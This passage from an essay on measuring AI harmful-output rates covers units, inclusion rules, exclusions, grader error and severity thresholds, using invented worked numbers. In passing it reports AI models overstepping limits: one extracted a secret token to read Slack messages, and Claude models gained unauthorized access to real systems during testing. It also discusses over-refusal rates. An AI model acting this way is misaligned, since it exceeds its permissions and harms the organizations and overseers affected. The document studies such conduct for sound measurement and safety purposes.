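A small rate per call can also mean a large rate per task. If 0.8% of calls were irreversible and independent of one another, a task with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one. The real share is probably lower, because an agent that sends emails to customers will do so repeatedly while many others never do. Anthropic could not check this because it saw each call in its sample in isolation.

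Individual calls can also look harmless when the task as a whole is not. In one of OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model looked through a running service's settings, found a secret access token and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Inspecting settings is a normal part of debugging, but nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted the model to extract the token. A grader needs to see both the user's request and the sequence of actions to recognize the problem.

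A rate per task makes this possible, provided that the grader sees the whole task. OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 coding tasks produced 34 flags for serious misbehavior by GPT-6 Astra (0.063%) and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). For each task, however, OpenAI kept the earlier conversation fixed and had the model generate only the final turn. This helps the comparison by giving both models the same starting point, but it leaves out anything they might have done earlier. If a complete task had ten turns, each with the same independent risk as the final one, GPT-6 Astra would receive at least one serious flag in about 0.6% of tasks instead of 0.063%.

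A session can include several tasks and many queries. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which pass queries on some topics to a less capable model, trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. This roughly shows how often users will notice the safeguards, but not what share of queries they affect. If each session contained 50 queries and the safeguards triggered on one query in 5% of sessions, they would affect 0.1% of queries.

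Units of agent work also vary greatly in size. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but in early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes. A rate per turn gives a quick edit the same weight as a run 60 times as long. Counting harmful events per hour of autonomous work would adjust for duration, much as counting crashes per million miles adjusts for distance in self-driving cars. However, if two agents did the same work and caused the same number of harmful events, the faster one would have the higher rate.

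The numerator has to use the same unit as the denominator. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of test transcripts that found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorized access to an organization's real systems. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the review covered more than 141,000 items. Dividing three by 141,000 gives about 2 per 100,000, but this is a rate per transcript only if each incident took place within a single transcript. If one incident spanned ten transcripts, all ten would belong in the numerator.

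## Deciding which interactions are in and which are out

Once a developer has settled on a question and a unit, the inclusion rule determines which messages, conversations or tasks enter the denominator. The rule should be specific enough that two analysts who apply it separately to the same log get the same valid set. It usually has to cover six things:

- *Product surface*: the app, website or application programming interface (API) through which people reach the system. Developers use an API to build a model into their own products.
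- *User group*, such as adults, teenagers or business customers.
- *Language*, including what happens to conversations that mix several.
- *Time window*, with a start and an end.
- *User journey*, if the metric covers only one kind of use.
- *Scope*: the model alone, or the whole system with its standing instructions and filters.

Williams and colleagues published a rule of this kind for the production rates in their study of OpenAI's models. They counted only ChatGPT conversations with the "Thinking" models of the GPT-5 series, from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, which do not appear in the user's history, and traffic from OpenAI employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the coding agent Codex. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process. They describe the resulting rates as most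 representative of "this filtered slice of production traffic".

Some of these exclusions protect privacy and some separate one product from another, but conversations with attachments are excluded for purely technical reasons. This removes, for example, a conversation in which a user uploads a blood test and asks what to do about it. The paper does not give the share of traffic that each exclusion removed, so a reader cannot work out how far the rates might be from those for ChatGPT as a whole.

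The time windows also differ. For GPT-5.4, the researchers decided before seeing the results to measure from 7 to 21 days after release, in March, so they could not pick a favorable period. For GPT-5, the window ran from August 7, 2025, the date of the model's system card, to November 11. Unlike the GPT-5.4 rates, the GPT-5 rates therefore include the first week, when many people try out a new model, and three months of changing use.

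Pooling results across languages can hide poor performance in one of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 combines Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian in its main figure for harmful requests. Through the API, 3.66% of the model's replies helped with the requested harm. If each language had the same number of prompts, a rate of 2% in six languages and 13.6% in the seventh would produce that figure.

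The choice of user group can change the definition of harm as well as the denominator. OpenAI applies stricter limits for users under 18 on subjects such as eating disorders and sexual content, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult may count as a failure for a teenager. Because the company often has to predict a user's age, some users will be in the wrong group.

### One journey in full

Suppose the company behind the example log wants a harmful-output rate for adults who ask its chat app about a dose of medicine. It could write the following rule.

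| Part of the rule | Definition |
|---|---|
| Surface | The chat app, excluding the API |
| User group | Accounts whose holders are adults |
| Language | English and Spanish, the languages in which the company has checked its grader |
| Time window | Journeys that start between Monday and Sunday of one week |
| Scope | The whole system, as the user encounters it |
| Start | The first message that asks how much of a medicine a person should take, or how often |
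| End | The last reply about that medicine before the user changes the subject or leaves |
| Good | No reply gives a dose above the official maximum, the chatbot asks about age or other medicines if the safe dose depends on them, and it urges immediate help if the user describes an overdose |

The point at which a journey ends matters because the danger may appear only in a follow-up. A user could ask for the usual dose of a painkiller, receive a correct answer and then mention having already taken twenty tablets. If the journey ended with the first reply, it would count as good whatever the chatbot said next.

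None of the conditions for entering the valid set depends on the chatbot's reply. If the rule admitted only conversations in which the chatbot stated a dose, a new version of the chatbot that first asked for the user's weight would have a smaller denominator than the old one, even if users asked both versions identical questions. As far as possible, validity should depend on facts that are settled before the system responds.

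Suppose a classifier finds 5,000 conversations about doses in the example log. Of these, 500 come from teenagers, 300 are in other languages and 200 are about pets. Excluding them leaves 4,000 valid journeys. If 12 of those contain a harmful reply, the harmful-output rate is 0.3%, or 300 per 100,000, and 99.7% of the journeys are good.

The classifier's mistakes can greatly affect this result. If it missed another 400 valid journeys, and 12 of those were harmful because the users wrote in slang or never named the medicine, the true rate would be 24 out of 4,400, or 545 per 100,000. The classifier would have found 91% of the valid journeys but only half of the harmful ones. Staff therefore need to read a random sample of the conversations it rejected as well as those it accepted.

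### When the mix of journeys changes

A company may pool several journeys into one indicator. For example, it might combine questions about doses with questions about side effects, and a flu outbreak might then triple the number of dose questions.

| Journey | Week 1: valid | Week 1: harmful | Week 2: valid | Week 2: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 4,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 36 |
| Side effects | 16,000 | 4 | 16,000 | 4 |
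| Both | 20,000 | 16 | 28,000 | 40 |

The rate for each journey is the same in both weeks, at 300 per 100,000 for doses and 25 per 100,000 for side effects. The pooled rate still rises from 80 to 143 per 100,000 because dose questions grow from 20% to 43% of the valid set.

This effect can conceal a real improvement. Suppose engineers had reduced the rate for doses to 200 per 100,000 in the second week. That week would have had 24 harmful dose journeys and 4 harmful side-effect journeys, for a pooled rate of 100 per 100,000. The pooled rate would have risen by 25% even though dose journeys had become safer and the rate for side-effect journeys had not changed.

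To remove the effect, an analyst can apply the first week's shares to the second week's rates:

(0.2 × 200) + (0.8 × 25) = 60 per 100,000

On this measure, harm fell by 25%. The fixed shares make it easier to see what the engineers achieved, but users in the second week actually experienced a rate of 100, so the company should publish both figures. It also has to update the shares if the way people use the chatbot changes permanently.

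### The model alone or the whole system

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A test of the model alone should therefore give the same result for both. When Anthropic tested the predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without production safeguards, the models gave harmless replies to 96.94% and 97.09% of harmful requests, a difference within the margin of error. A test of the whole system, including safeguards, could give very different results for requests that Fable's safeguards block.

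Developers have good reasons to test the model alone. OpenAI does so to make sure the model's own behavior is acceptable before adding other safeguards. Such a test can also reveal a decline in the model's behavior that a filter would hide. But an estimate of how often users receive harmful replies must count only events that pass through the system those users have.

There are also intermediate cases. Anthropic reports results for its models both through the API with no added instructions and on its consumer service, claude.ai, where a system prompt gives the model standing instructions. The results for Claude Opus 5 differ considerably between the two.

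| Measure | API, no instructions | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to harmful requests | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Refusals of benign requests | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Child-safety conversations handled appropriately throughout | 86% | 99% |

Opus 5 gave harmful replies to a 60% smaller share of harmful requests on claude.ai than through the API, but it refused benign requests about five times as often. The system prompt may not explain the whole difference, because Opus 5 on claude.ai always uses "thinking", in which the model reasons before it answers, while Anthropic's API figures combine runs with and without it.

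The choice of surface can reverse a ranking. On harmful requests through the API, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmless replies 97.46% of the time, compared with 96.65% for Claude Sonnet 5. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 scored higher, with 99.20% compared with 98.79% for Opus 4.8.

The consumer service sometimes scores worse than the API. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports tests in which a simulated user tried over several messages to make a model break its election rules. Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved appropriately throughout 93% of these conversations on the API and 87% on claude.ai. For its successor, Haiku 5.5, the figures were 99% and 98%. The effect of the surface therefore varies with the model and the risk, so an analyst can't use a standard correction to convert one surface's rate into the other's.

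Scope can also vary within one report. OpenAI ran its main challenging prompts on GPT-6 Astra by itself, but tested the model's behavior toward teenagers with the protections for under-18s in place. Any difference between the two sets of scores could therefore come from the users, the safeguards, or both.

### The dispute over voting answers

A disagreement about chatbots' voting information shortly before the 2026 US midterm elections centered on the product surface. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voter questions to seven chatbots. In October, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. The error rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one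 in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

Anthropic objected that the nonprofit had done part of its research through an API, so some of Claude's key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and the web interface and found them similar.

Anthropic's objection is about what the rate is meant to measure. The researchers warned about harm to voters, who mostly use the consumer product, so a rate measured through the API supports that warning only if the two perform similarly on voting questions. Anthropic's own tests found similar performance in some cases but not others. The nonprofit's direct comparison is therefore the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on the number of questions. With 100 questions put to each and an error rate of about one in three, the margin of error on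 the difference would be about 13 percentage points, so the comparison could easily miss a real gap of 8 points.

Meta had raised the same objection in early 2024. AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* reported that election officials and AI researchers had used APIs to question five models, including Meta's Llama 2, and judged more than half of the answers inaccurate. In CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers. When the company put the same prompts to its public product, Meta AI, most of the replies directed users to official sources. This showed that it mattered which product was tested, but it did not establish an error rate for the public product, because "most" could mean anything over half.

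### What an exclusion does to the rate

A short formula gives the effect of any exclusion. Suppose there are *N* events with a harmful-output rate of *r*, so that *rN* of them are harmful. An analyst excludes a share *e* of the events, and the rate among the excluded events is *r_e*. The exclusion removes *eN* events, of which *e* × *r_e* × *N* are harmful. Dividing the remaining harmful events by the remaining events cancels *N* and gives

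new rate = (*r* − *e* × *r_e*) / (1 − *e*)

In the example log, deliberate attempts are 0.2% of conversations and have a rate of 5%. Without them, the overall rate of 0.0337% becomes

(0.0337% − 0.002 × 5%) / 0.998 = 0.0237%

or 23.7 per 100,000 instead of 33.7. Excluding one conversation in 500 lowers the rate by 30%.

Subtracting the old rate from the new one shows which way an exclusion moves the result:

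change = *e* × (*r* − *r_e*) / (1 − *e*)

Excluding events lowers the rate if they are more harmful than average, raises it if they are less harmful, and leaves it unchanged if they are equally harmful. A tiny exclusion can therefore matter much more than a large one. To judge an exclusion, a reader needs to know both the share of events removed and the rate among them.

### Test traffic

Most companies have good reason to exclude their own tests from a production rate. Automated checks send the same harmless prompt thousands of times, while safety staff deliberately provoke harmful replies, and neither shows what happens to users.

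Analysts should exclude tests based on the account or program that sent the request, because real conversations can look like tests. Williams and colleagues had a model classify conversations as real use or evaluations, and it labeled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as evaluations. In most of these, users were informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Suppose an analyst removed the same share of the example log, and all of it was real use. If the removed conversations contained no harm, the rate would rise to 35.6 per 100,000. If harm was five times as common in them as in the whole log, the rate would fall to 26.0.

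Employees also use AI systems for ordinary work. Williams and colleagues excluded employees from their ChatGPT rates, but they separately studied about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff because a model can also do damage inside the company. One metric can reasonably exclude employee traffic that another includes.

### Users who opt out

A company should respect a user's choice to keep conversations out of its research, even though the missing conversations may be unusual. People could plausibly choose a temporary chat because they want to discuss something embarrassing, dangerous or illegal.

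The formula can at least show how much this might matter. Suppose 20% of conversations are unavailable and the rate among the rest is 33.7 per 100,000. If the missing conversations have the same rate, nothing changes. If their rate is twice as high, the rate for all users is

(0.8 × 33.7) + (0.2 × 67.4) = 40.4 per 100,000

Sampling more of the available conversations would not reduce the uncertainty caused by the missing ones. The company can publish the share of conversations that is missing, limit its claim to users who allow analysis, and use test prompts to examine subjects that people may prefer to discuss privately.

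### Errors and timeouts

If a server fails before the user receives anything, there is no output to judge, and counting the failure as safe would make a broken service look safer. Suppose an outage stops half of the conversations in the example log, regardless of subject. The number of harmful conversations would fall to about 168, and dividing by all 1,000,000 attempted conversations would give about 17 per 100,000, half the correct rate. Dividing by the 500,000 conversations that took place gives the correct rate of 33.7. Outages belong in a separate measure of availability.

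The inclusion rule should exclude an error only if no output reached the user and the system took no action before the failure. Many chatbots display a reply while they are still writing it, so a user may have read dangerous instructions by the time the connection breaks. An agent may send an email or delete a file and then time out. Even when nothing happened before the failure, the lack of a reply could harm someone describing an overdose, which is a reason to report failures on urgent subjects separately.

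In a test, the tester can usually rerun a failed prompt, which is better than dropping it because failures may not be random. If long jailbreaks time out more often than simple questions, dropping the prompts that timed out makes the test easier.

### Unreadable outputs

Sometimes the grader cannot interpret a system's output. Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 language models how much responsibility or blame people deserved in short stories, on a scale from "no" to "high". They excluded invalid answers when calculating accuracy. When they tested whether a model ranked the people in a story as human judges did, they dropped every story with an invalid answer. The second rule can remove much more data. If 5% of answers were invalid at random and each story required three answers, about 14% of the stories would be dropped.

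Excluding such answers is reasonable when measuring the quality of a model's judgments, but in a safety test it can hide failures. An attacker may ask for an answer in code because they can read it and a filter or grader can't. A truncated answer may also contain a usable recipe.

A tester can calculate how much the unreadable outputs could change the harm rate. Suppose a model answers 1,000 prompts, and the grader can read 900 of the replies and finds 45 of those harmful. Excluding the other 100 gives a rate of 5%. If all 100 were safe, the rate would be 4.5%, and if all were harmful, it would be 14.5%. With a range that wide, someone should read the 100 replies.

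### Refusals

A refusal is an output in response to a real request, which is a reason to include it. The main reason to exclude refusals is to measure how often the system's answers are harmful. Suppose the chatbot refuses 1,000 of the 4,000 dose questions and gives harmful answers to 12 of the rest. The rate of harmful answers is 0.3% of all questions and 0.4% of answered questions.

The rate among answered questions can rise even when harm does not. If a more cautious version refused another 2,000 questions, all of which the old version had answered safely, this rate would rise to 1.2% although the number of harmful answers stayed at 12. The rate over all questions would stay at 0.3%, which correctly shows that harm did not increase but not that the chatbot became much less useful. This rate would be 0% for a chatbot that refused every question.

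For most purposes, refusals should stay in the denominator, and the over-refusal rate should be reported too. A refusal should not automatically count as safe, because a bare refusal may be a harmful response to someone in danger.

The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* includes a "reject rate", defined as rejected queries divided by all queries. It recommends pairing this rate with harm rates and with accuracy on the queries that the system accepts. In tests of Anthropic's coding agents, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of harmful requests and assisted with 98.9% of permitted ones, compared with 66.6% and 88.7% for Haiku 4.5. The two sets of requests were the same size, so if every permitted request without assistance counts as a refusal, the reject rate rose only from 39.0% to 42.7%. The reject rate alone therefore does not show that Haiku 5.5 did much better on both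 harmful and permitted requests.

Excluding every conversation that contains a refusal would also remove some failures. When NPR asked five chatbots to recommend candidates, all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, four listed candidates who matched the user's political preferences. The voting study calls such responses "leaky refusals".

### Prompts stopped by a filter

Many systems include a filter, a separate program that can block a request before the main model answers it. Suppose a filter blocked 1,500 of the 2,000 deliberate attempts in the example log, and the 100 harmful replies all came from the 500 that got through. The harmful-output rate among attempts is 5% (100 of 2,000) if the denominator includes blocked prompts and 20% (100 of 500) if it doesn't. Excluding them barely changes the rate for all conversations, which rises from 33.7 to 33.8 per 100,000.

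The 5% measures how well the whole system resists attack, and the 20% measures what happens once a prompt has passed the filter. Neither is the rate for the model alone, because the log does not show how the model would have answered the 1,500 blocked prompts. To find out, the company would have to run those prompts without the filter in a controlled test.

A rate that excludes blocked prompts is hard to compare over time because every change to the filter changes the valid set. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing. If the example filter blocked 55% fewer attempts, it would stop 675 instead of 1,500. If the model then safely refused all 825 newly admitted prompts, the rate of harmful replies among prompts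 that got through would fall from 20% to 7.5%, while the number of harmful replies and the rate over all attempts stayed the same.

When a request to Fable is blocked, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity, and Claude Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology. A rate for the whole system should count the request once, using the answer the user received. A rate for Fable's model alone should exclude that answer from both the numerator and the denominator. The Interconnects newsletter article *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* similarly says that the public may not get the capability test scores Anthropic published for Fable 5, because the filters send some prompts to a weaker model.

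Outside testers can make these distinctions only if they know when a safeguard has affected a reply. Anthropic told users when Fable 5 passed a request to another model. But Interconnects reports that, at the model's release, other safeguards made it less effective on requests about developing advanced language models, and users got no notice when this happened. A tester could not have identified those requests from the replies alone.

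### Hostile users

It makes sense for a reliability indicator to count only calls from logged-in users. If an attacker floods a website with requests and most of them fail, those failures harm nobody, and counting them would hide how well the site served its customers.

A safety rate for harmful outputs should include interactions with hostile users, because excluding them would leave out some of the most serious harms. Someone who obtains instructions for a weapon or a convincing fraud may use them against people who have never used the chatbot. The developer controls how the system responds to attacks, even though it does not control who makes them.

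There is still a good argument for reporting attacks separately. A single automated account could start 10,000 conversations overnight and obtain harmful replies in 5% of them. Adding these conversations to the example log would raise the overall rate from 33.7 to 82.9 per 100,000, even though nothing had changed for other users. A company can publish the rate with and without deliberate attempts, along with the number of attempts. It can also limit how many conversations from one account enter the valid set, which reduces a single attacker's influence without ignoring attacks.

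The company has to label users or conversations as hostile without looking at whether the attack worked. Suppose staff investigate only after they find a harmful reply, and then exclude the conversation as misuse. In the example log, they would remove the 100 successful attempts and leave the 1,900 unsuccessful ones. The overall rate would again be 23.7 per 100,000, but the remaining attempts would have a harmful-output rate of zero.

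## Setting the thresholds that separate safe from harmful

Harm and relevance are both matters of degree. A reply can be slightly or gravely harmful, and a conversation can mention suicide in passing or discuss nothing else. To turn such degrees into a rate, a developer may have to set three thresholds:

- *The severity cut-off* is the level of harm at which an output counts as harmful. It affects only the numerator.
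- *The selection cut-off* is the score that a classifier must give an interaction to admit it to a valid set limited to one subject. It affects the denominator and can affect the numerator too.
- *The target* is the rate that the system has to meet. It changes neither count, but it determines whether the result is acceptable.

### How severe an output must be

Microsoft sells developers automated graders that score violent, sexual, hateful and self-harm content from 0 to 7. By default, a score of 4 or higher fails. The company calls the share of failing outputs the "defect rate".

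For self-harm, levels 2 and 3 cover fiction and real accounts that mention the subject without graphic detail. Levels 4 and 5 include direct instructions for injuring oneself, and levels 6 and 7 include detailed instructions for suicide. A developer who lowered the threshold from 3 to 1 could count a short story about a character who self-harms as a defect, while one who raised it to 5 could let instructions for self-injury pass. In its guidance on these graders, Microsoft suggests adjusting the threshold for fields that treat some content more sensitively. A tutoring app for children and a writing tool for crime novelists could reasonably use different thresholds, but their defect rates would then not be comparable.

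Moving the threshold by one point can matter a lot in the example log. In this invented distribution, a perfect grader scores every conversation from 0 to 7, and the 337 conversations that score 4 or higher are the harmful ones.

| Lowest score that counts as harmful | Harmful conversations | Harmful per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 937 | 93.7 |
| 4 | 337 | 33.7 |
| 5 | 147 | 14.7 |
| 6 | 57 | 5.7 |
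| 7 | 12 | 1.2 |

Lowering the cut-off from 4 to 3 nearly triples the rate, and raising it to 5 cuts the rate by more than half. The written rule also has to state whether a score equal to the cut-off counts as harmful. *A Framework for Automated Measurement of Responsible AI Harms* (Magooda, Helyar and colleagues, 2023), an early Microsoft description of the defect rate, gives the example of counting any score of 7 or more out of 10 as a defect. But its formula counts only scores above the threshold, so an analyst who entered 7 would leave out every output that scored exactly 7.

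In real traffic, moving the threshold can change the rate much more. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The study rated each risk as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a mild case might be failing to correct a mistaken statistic, while a severe one might be confirming a user's delusion about a government plot. Severe risks to beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Counting every case rated mild or above would give a rate of at least 1.5%, about 20 times the rate for severe cases alone. For distorted actions, where severe cases were rarer, the same change would raise the rate more than 80 times.

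The cut-off can also change how much better one model looks than another. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had people rate responses from two OpenAI models on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and counted ratings of 2 and 3 as safe. By this standard, 15% of responses from the older model, o3, were unsafe, compared with 10% from GPT-5 Thinking, a reduction of a third. If only ratings of 0 count as unsafe, the reduction is a half.

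On prompts about biological risks, Yuan and colleagues also had a model grade how harmful the unsafe answers were. It rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. Two models with the same rate of unsafe answers could therefore differ almost threefold in how often they give moderately or highly harmful ones. A higher threshold for harm might even reverse a ranking. In a controlled comparison of two training methods, the newer method did slightly worse on malicious requests, but Yuan and colleagues think its additional failures were probably less severe.

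A pass-fail score may not match any threshold on a severity scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades AI agents by the most serious action they take in each test episode. Without defenses, GPT-4o mini peaked at level 3 in 8% of episodes, level 4 in 60% and level 6 in 2%. Counting episodes at level 3 and above gives 70%, at level 4 and above 62%, and at level 6 2%, but the pass-fail attack success rate was 48%. Adding a filter on the agent's tools cut the attack success rate to zero, although one episode still reached level 4 by another route.

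### Whether the grader can apply the cut-off

Developers often report how closely a grader's severity scores match human ratings. Magooda and colleagues had people and GPT-4 rate 266 answers from 1 to 5 for how well a source supported them. The scores were identical for 60% of the answers and within one point for 80.5%. Sharma and colleagues' grader was within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time.

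A grader can agree with people to within one level and still apply the cut-off incorrectly. If a person gives an output a 3 on Microsoft's scale and the grader gives it a 4, they are one level apart but disagree about whether the output is harmful. A developer who publishes a pass-fail rate should therefore report agreement on the pass-fail label and have people check extra outputs near the cut-off.

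Graders can also misjudge outputs that are far from the threshold. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nearly 20 methods of detecting harmful responses. It defines a response as harmful only if the response is unsafe, addresses the request and gives effective help. The best method scored 0.823 out of 1 for ranking harmful responses above harmless ones. Graders based on language models had particular trouble with empty promises, such as a reply that offers a step-by-step guide and then stops. One grader gave these replies an average harmfulness score of 0.961 out of 1, even though it was instructed to treat them as safe. A model that often makes such promises and then stops could therefore receive a harmful-output rate far above its true one.

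### Why rare harms produce so many false alarms

With *a* for the true rate, and TPR and FPR for the grader's true and false positive rates, the earlier formula for grader error becomes

observed rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

When harm is rare, the second term can be larger than the first. In the example log, a grader might have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
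|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 303 | 34 | 337 |
| Safe | 1,000 | 998,663 | 999,663 |
| Total | 1,303 | 998,697 | 1,000,000 |

The observed rate is 0.13%, almost four times the true rate of 0.034%, and only 23% of the flags are correct. Yet the grader labels 99.9% of conversations correctly. A grader that called every conversation safe would catch no harmful conversations but would be right 99.97% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a grader for rare harms.

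More informative measures are precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, which is another name for the TPR. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its mental health figures to increase recall, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If a test were right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, screening a million people would identify 99 of the 100 who were sick but also flag 9,999 healthy ones.

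OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or one in 10,000, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If its system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 20,000, false alarms would account for about half of that figure. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change numbers this low.

Limiting the valid set to a subject where harm is more common reduces the problem. If the example grader read only the 28,000 conversations on sensitive subjects, it would catch 126 of the 140 harmful ones and wrongly flag 28 safe ones. About 82% of its flags would be correct, and the observed rate would be 0.55% instead of the true 0.5%. But safe conversations about suicide are probably harder to grade than ones about recipes. If the FPR rose to 1% on these subjects, the observed rate would be 1.4% and only 31% of the flags would be correct.

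### Recovering the true rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives

*a* = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, and estimates the grader's error rates from a set of human-labeled answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes the grader does better than random guessing, meaning the grader's TPR must exceed its FPR. For the example log, the correction is (0.1303% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), which gives the true rate of 0.0337%.

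The correction becomes unstable when the observed rate is close to the FPR, because the numerator is then a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If staff had estimated the example grader's FPR as 0.11% instead of 0.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.023%, a third too low. An estimate of 0.14% would make the corrected rate negative. To estimate the FPR to within 0.01 percentage points, staff would have to check roughly 380,000 safe conversations.

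When correcting an observed rate for false positives gives a negative number, analysts usually replace it with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this in a study of scientific peer review, where a classifier identified review comments that made similar points. The classifier's estimated false positive rate was 3.2%, based on 3 mistakes in 94 cases, so any observed rate below 3.2% became a corrected rate of zero. In a safety report, a zero obtained this way would mean only that any real harm could not be distinguished from the grader's false alarms.

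A grader can also miss most harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader for AI agents that handle transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. The paper concludes that a rate of 0% from such a grader places no limit on the true rate unless people independently check some of the conversations. A grader that cannot recognize a kind of failure will report 0% however common that failure is.

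The correction also becomes unstable when TPR and FPR are close, because it divides by the difference between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this difference for models that graded answers to exam questions. The smallest difference, on biology questions, was 0.094, so the correction would multiply any error in the numerator more than tenfold. The margin of error for that difference included zero, so the grader may have been no better than chance.

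### Correcting a comparison

When a developer compares two systems, each needs its own error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues' two systems had measured rates of 46% and 60%, although both had a true rate of 50%. Using the separate error rates for each system removes the false difference:

- System A: (46% − 16%) / (76% − 16%) = 50%
- System B: (60% − 30%) / (90% − 30%) = 50%

If an analyst instead used the average error rates for both, a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%. This correction would widen the false gap from 14 to 23 percentage points.

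Fiedler found that correcting for grader errors can still put real models in the wrong order. On one of two exam subjects, a correction that used the same error rates for both models confidently ranked the less accurate one higher. Graders' errors also differ between models in safety tests. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose graders often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviors for harm, but rarely did so with other models. They recommend reporting a grader's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

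Another approach starts with human labels for a random sample of each model's answers and uses the grader only to adjust for differences between the sample and the remaining answers. This worked better in Fiedler's simulations when graders were poor, but people have to label new answers for every model.

For rare harms, the simplest approach is often to have reviewers read everything the grader flags. In the example log, they would read 1,303 conversations and confirm 303 as harmful. Dividing 303 by the TPR of 90% gives an estimate of about 337 harmful conversations, which no longer depends on the FPR. Reviewers would still have to estimate the TPR, which means finding harmful conversations the grader missed.

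*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assigned task. Software first checks for violations that it can verify mechanically, and a model judges only the remaining runs. Because the model flags too many runs, the paper supplements the uncorrected rate with a corrected one, so readers can see how much of the result depends on the correction.

### When people disagree about what is harmful

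TPR and FPR compare a grader with human labels, which are not always consistent either. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a response was desirable. OpenAI calls this fair reliability, but the percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often the clinicians rated responses as undesirable. Two clinicians who each rated 80% of responses as desirable at random would agree 68% of the time.

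Disagreement between clinicians limits how accurate a grader can appear. If two clinicians disagree about a quarter of the responses, the grader must disagree with one of them on each of those responses, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 87.5%. The grader's measured TPR also depends on whose labels the developer uses. More detailed guidelines can reduce the disagreement, but some of it reflects differences in clinical judgment. A developer can calculate the TPR once using only the responses that every clinician rated as undesirable, and again using those that at least one clinician did. The difference between the two results shows how much the TPR depends on disputed cases.

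### Which conversations count as sensitive

A metric for sensitive conversations usually relies on a classifier that scores each conversation. A strict cut-off on that score selects only obvious cases, while a loose one finds more of the sensitive conversations but also admits many ordinary ones. The following figures, invented for the example log, assume that the harm grader makes no mistakes.

| Selection | Conversations selected | Truly sensitive | Harmful | Harmful-output rate |
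|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cut-off | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80 | 0.80% |
| Perfect classifier | 28,000 | 28,000 | 140 | 0.50% |
| Loose cut-off | 100,000 | 27,000 | 145 | 0.145% |

The rate is more than five times as high with the strict cut-off as with the loose one, even though the chatbot gave the same replies. The loose cut-off finds nearly all the sensitive conversations, but it also includes 73,000 ordinary ones, only 7 of which are harmful. A company could therefore make its chatbot look much safer by loosening the classifier's cut-off.

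A strict cut-off can raise or lower the rate. A chatbot may respond well when a user openly mentions suicide but miss indirect hints. If only 30 of the 10,000 obvious conversations were harmful, the strict cut-off would give a rate of 0.3%, below the true 0.5%, because it would exclude the conversations that the chatbot handled worst.

One solution is to use a loose cut-off to find candidates and then have people or a more careful grader remove the ordinary conversations. The company should also publish the classifier's precision and recall, and use the same classifier and cut-off for every period or model it compares.

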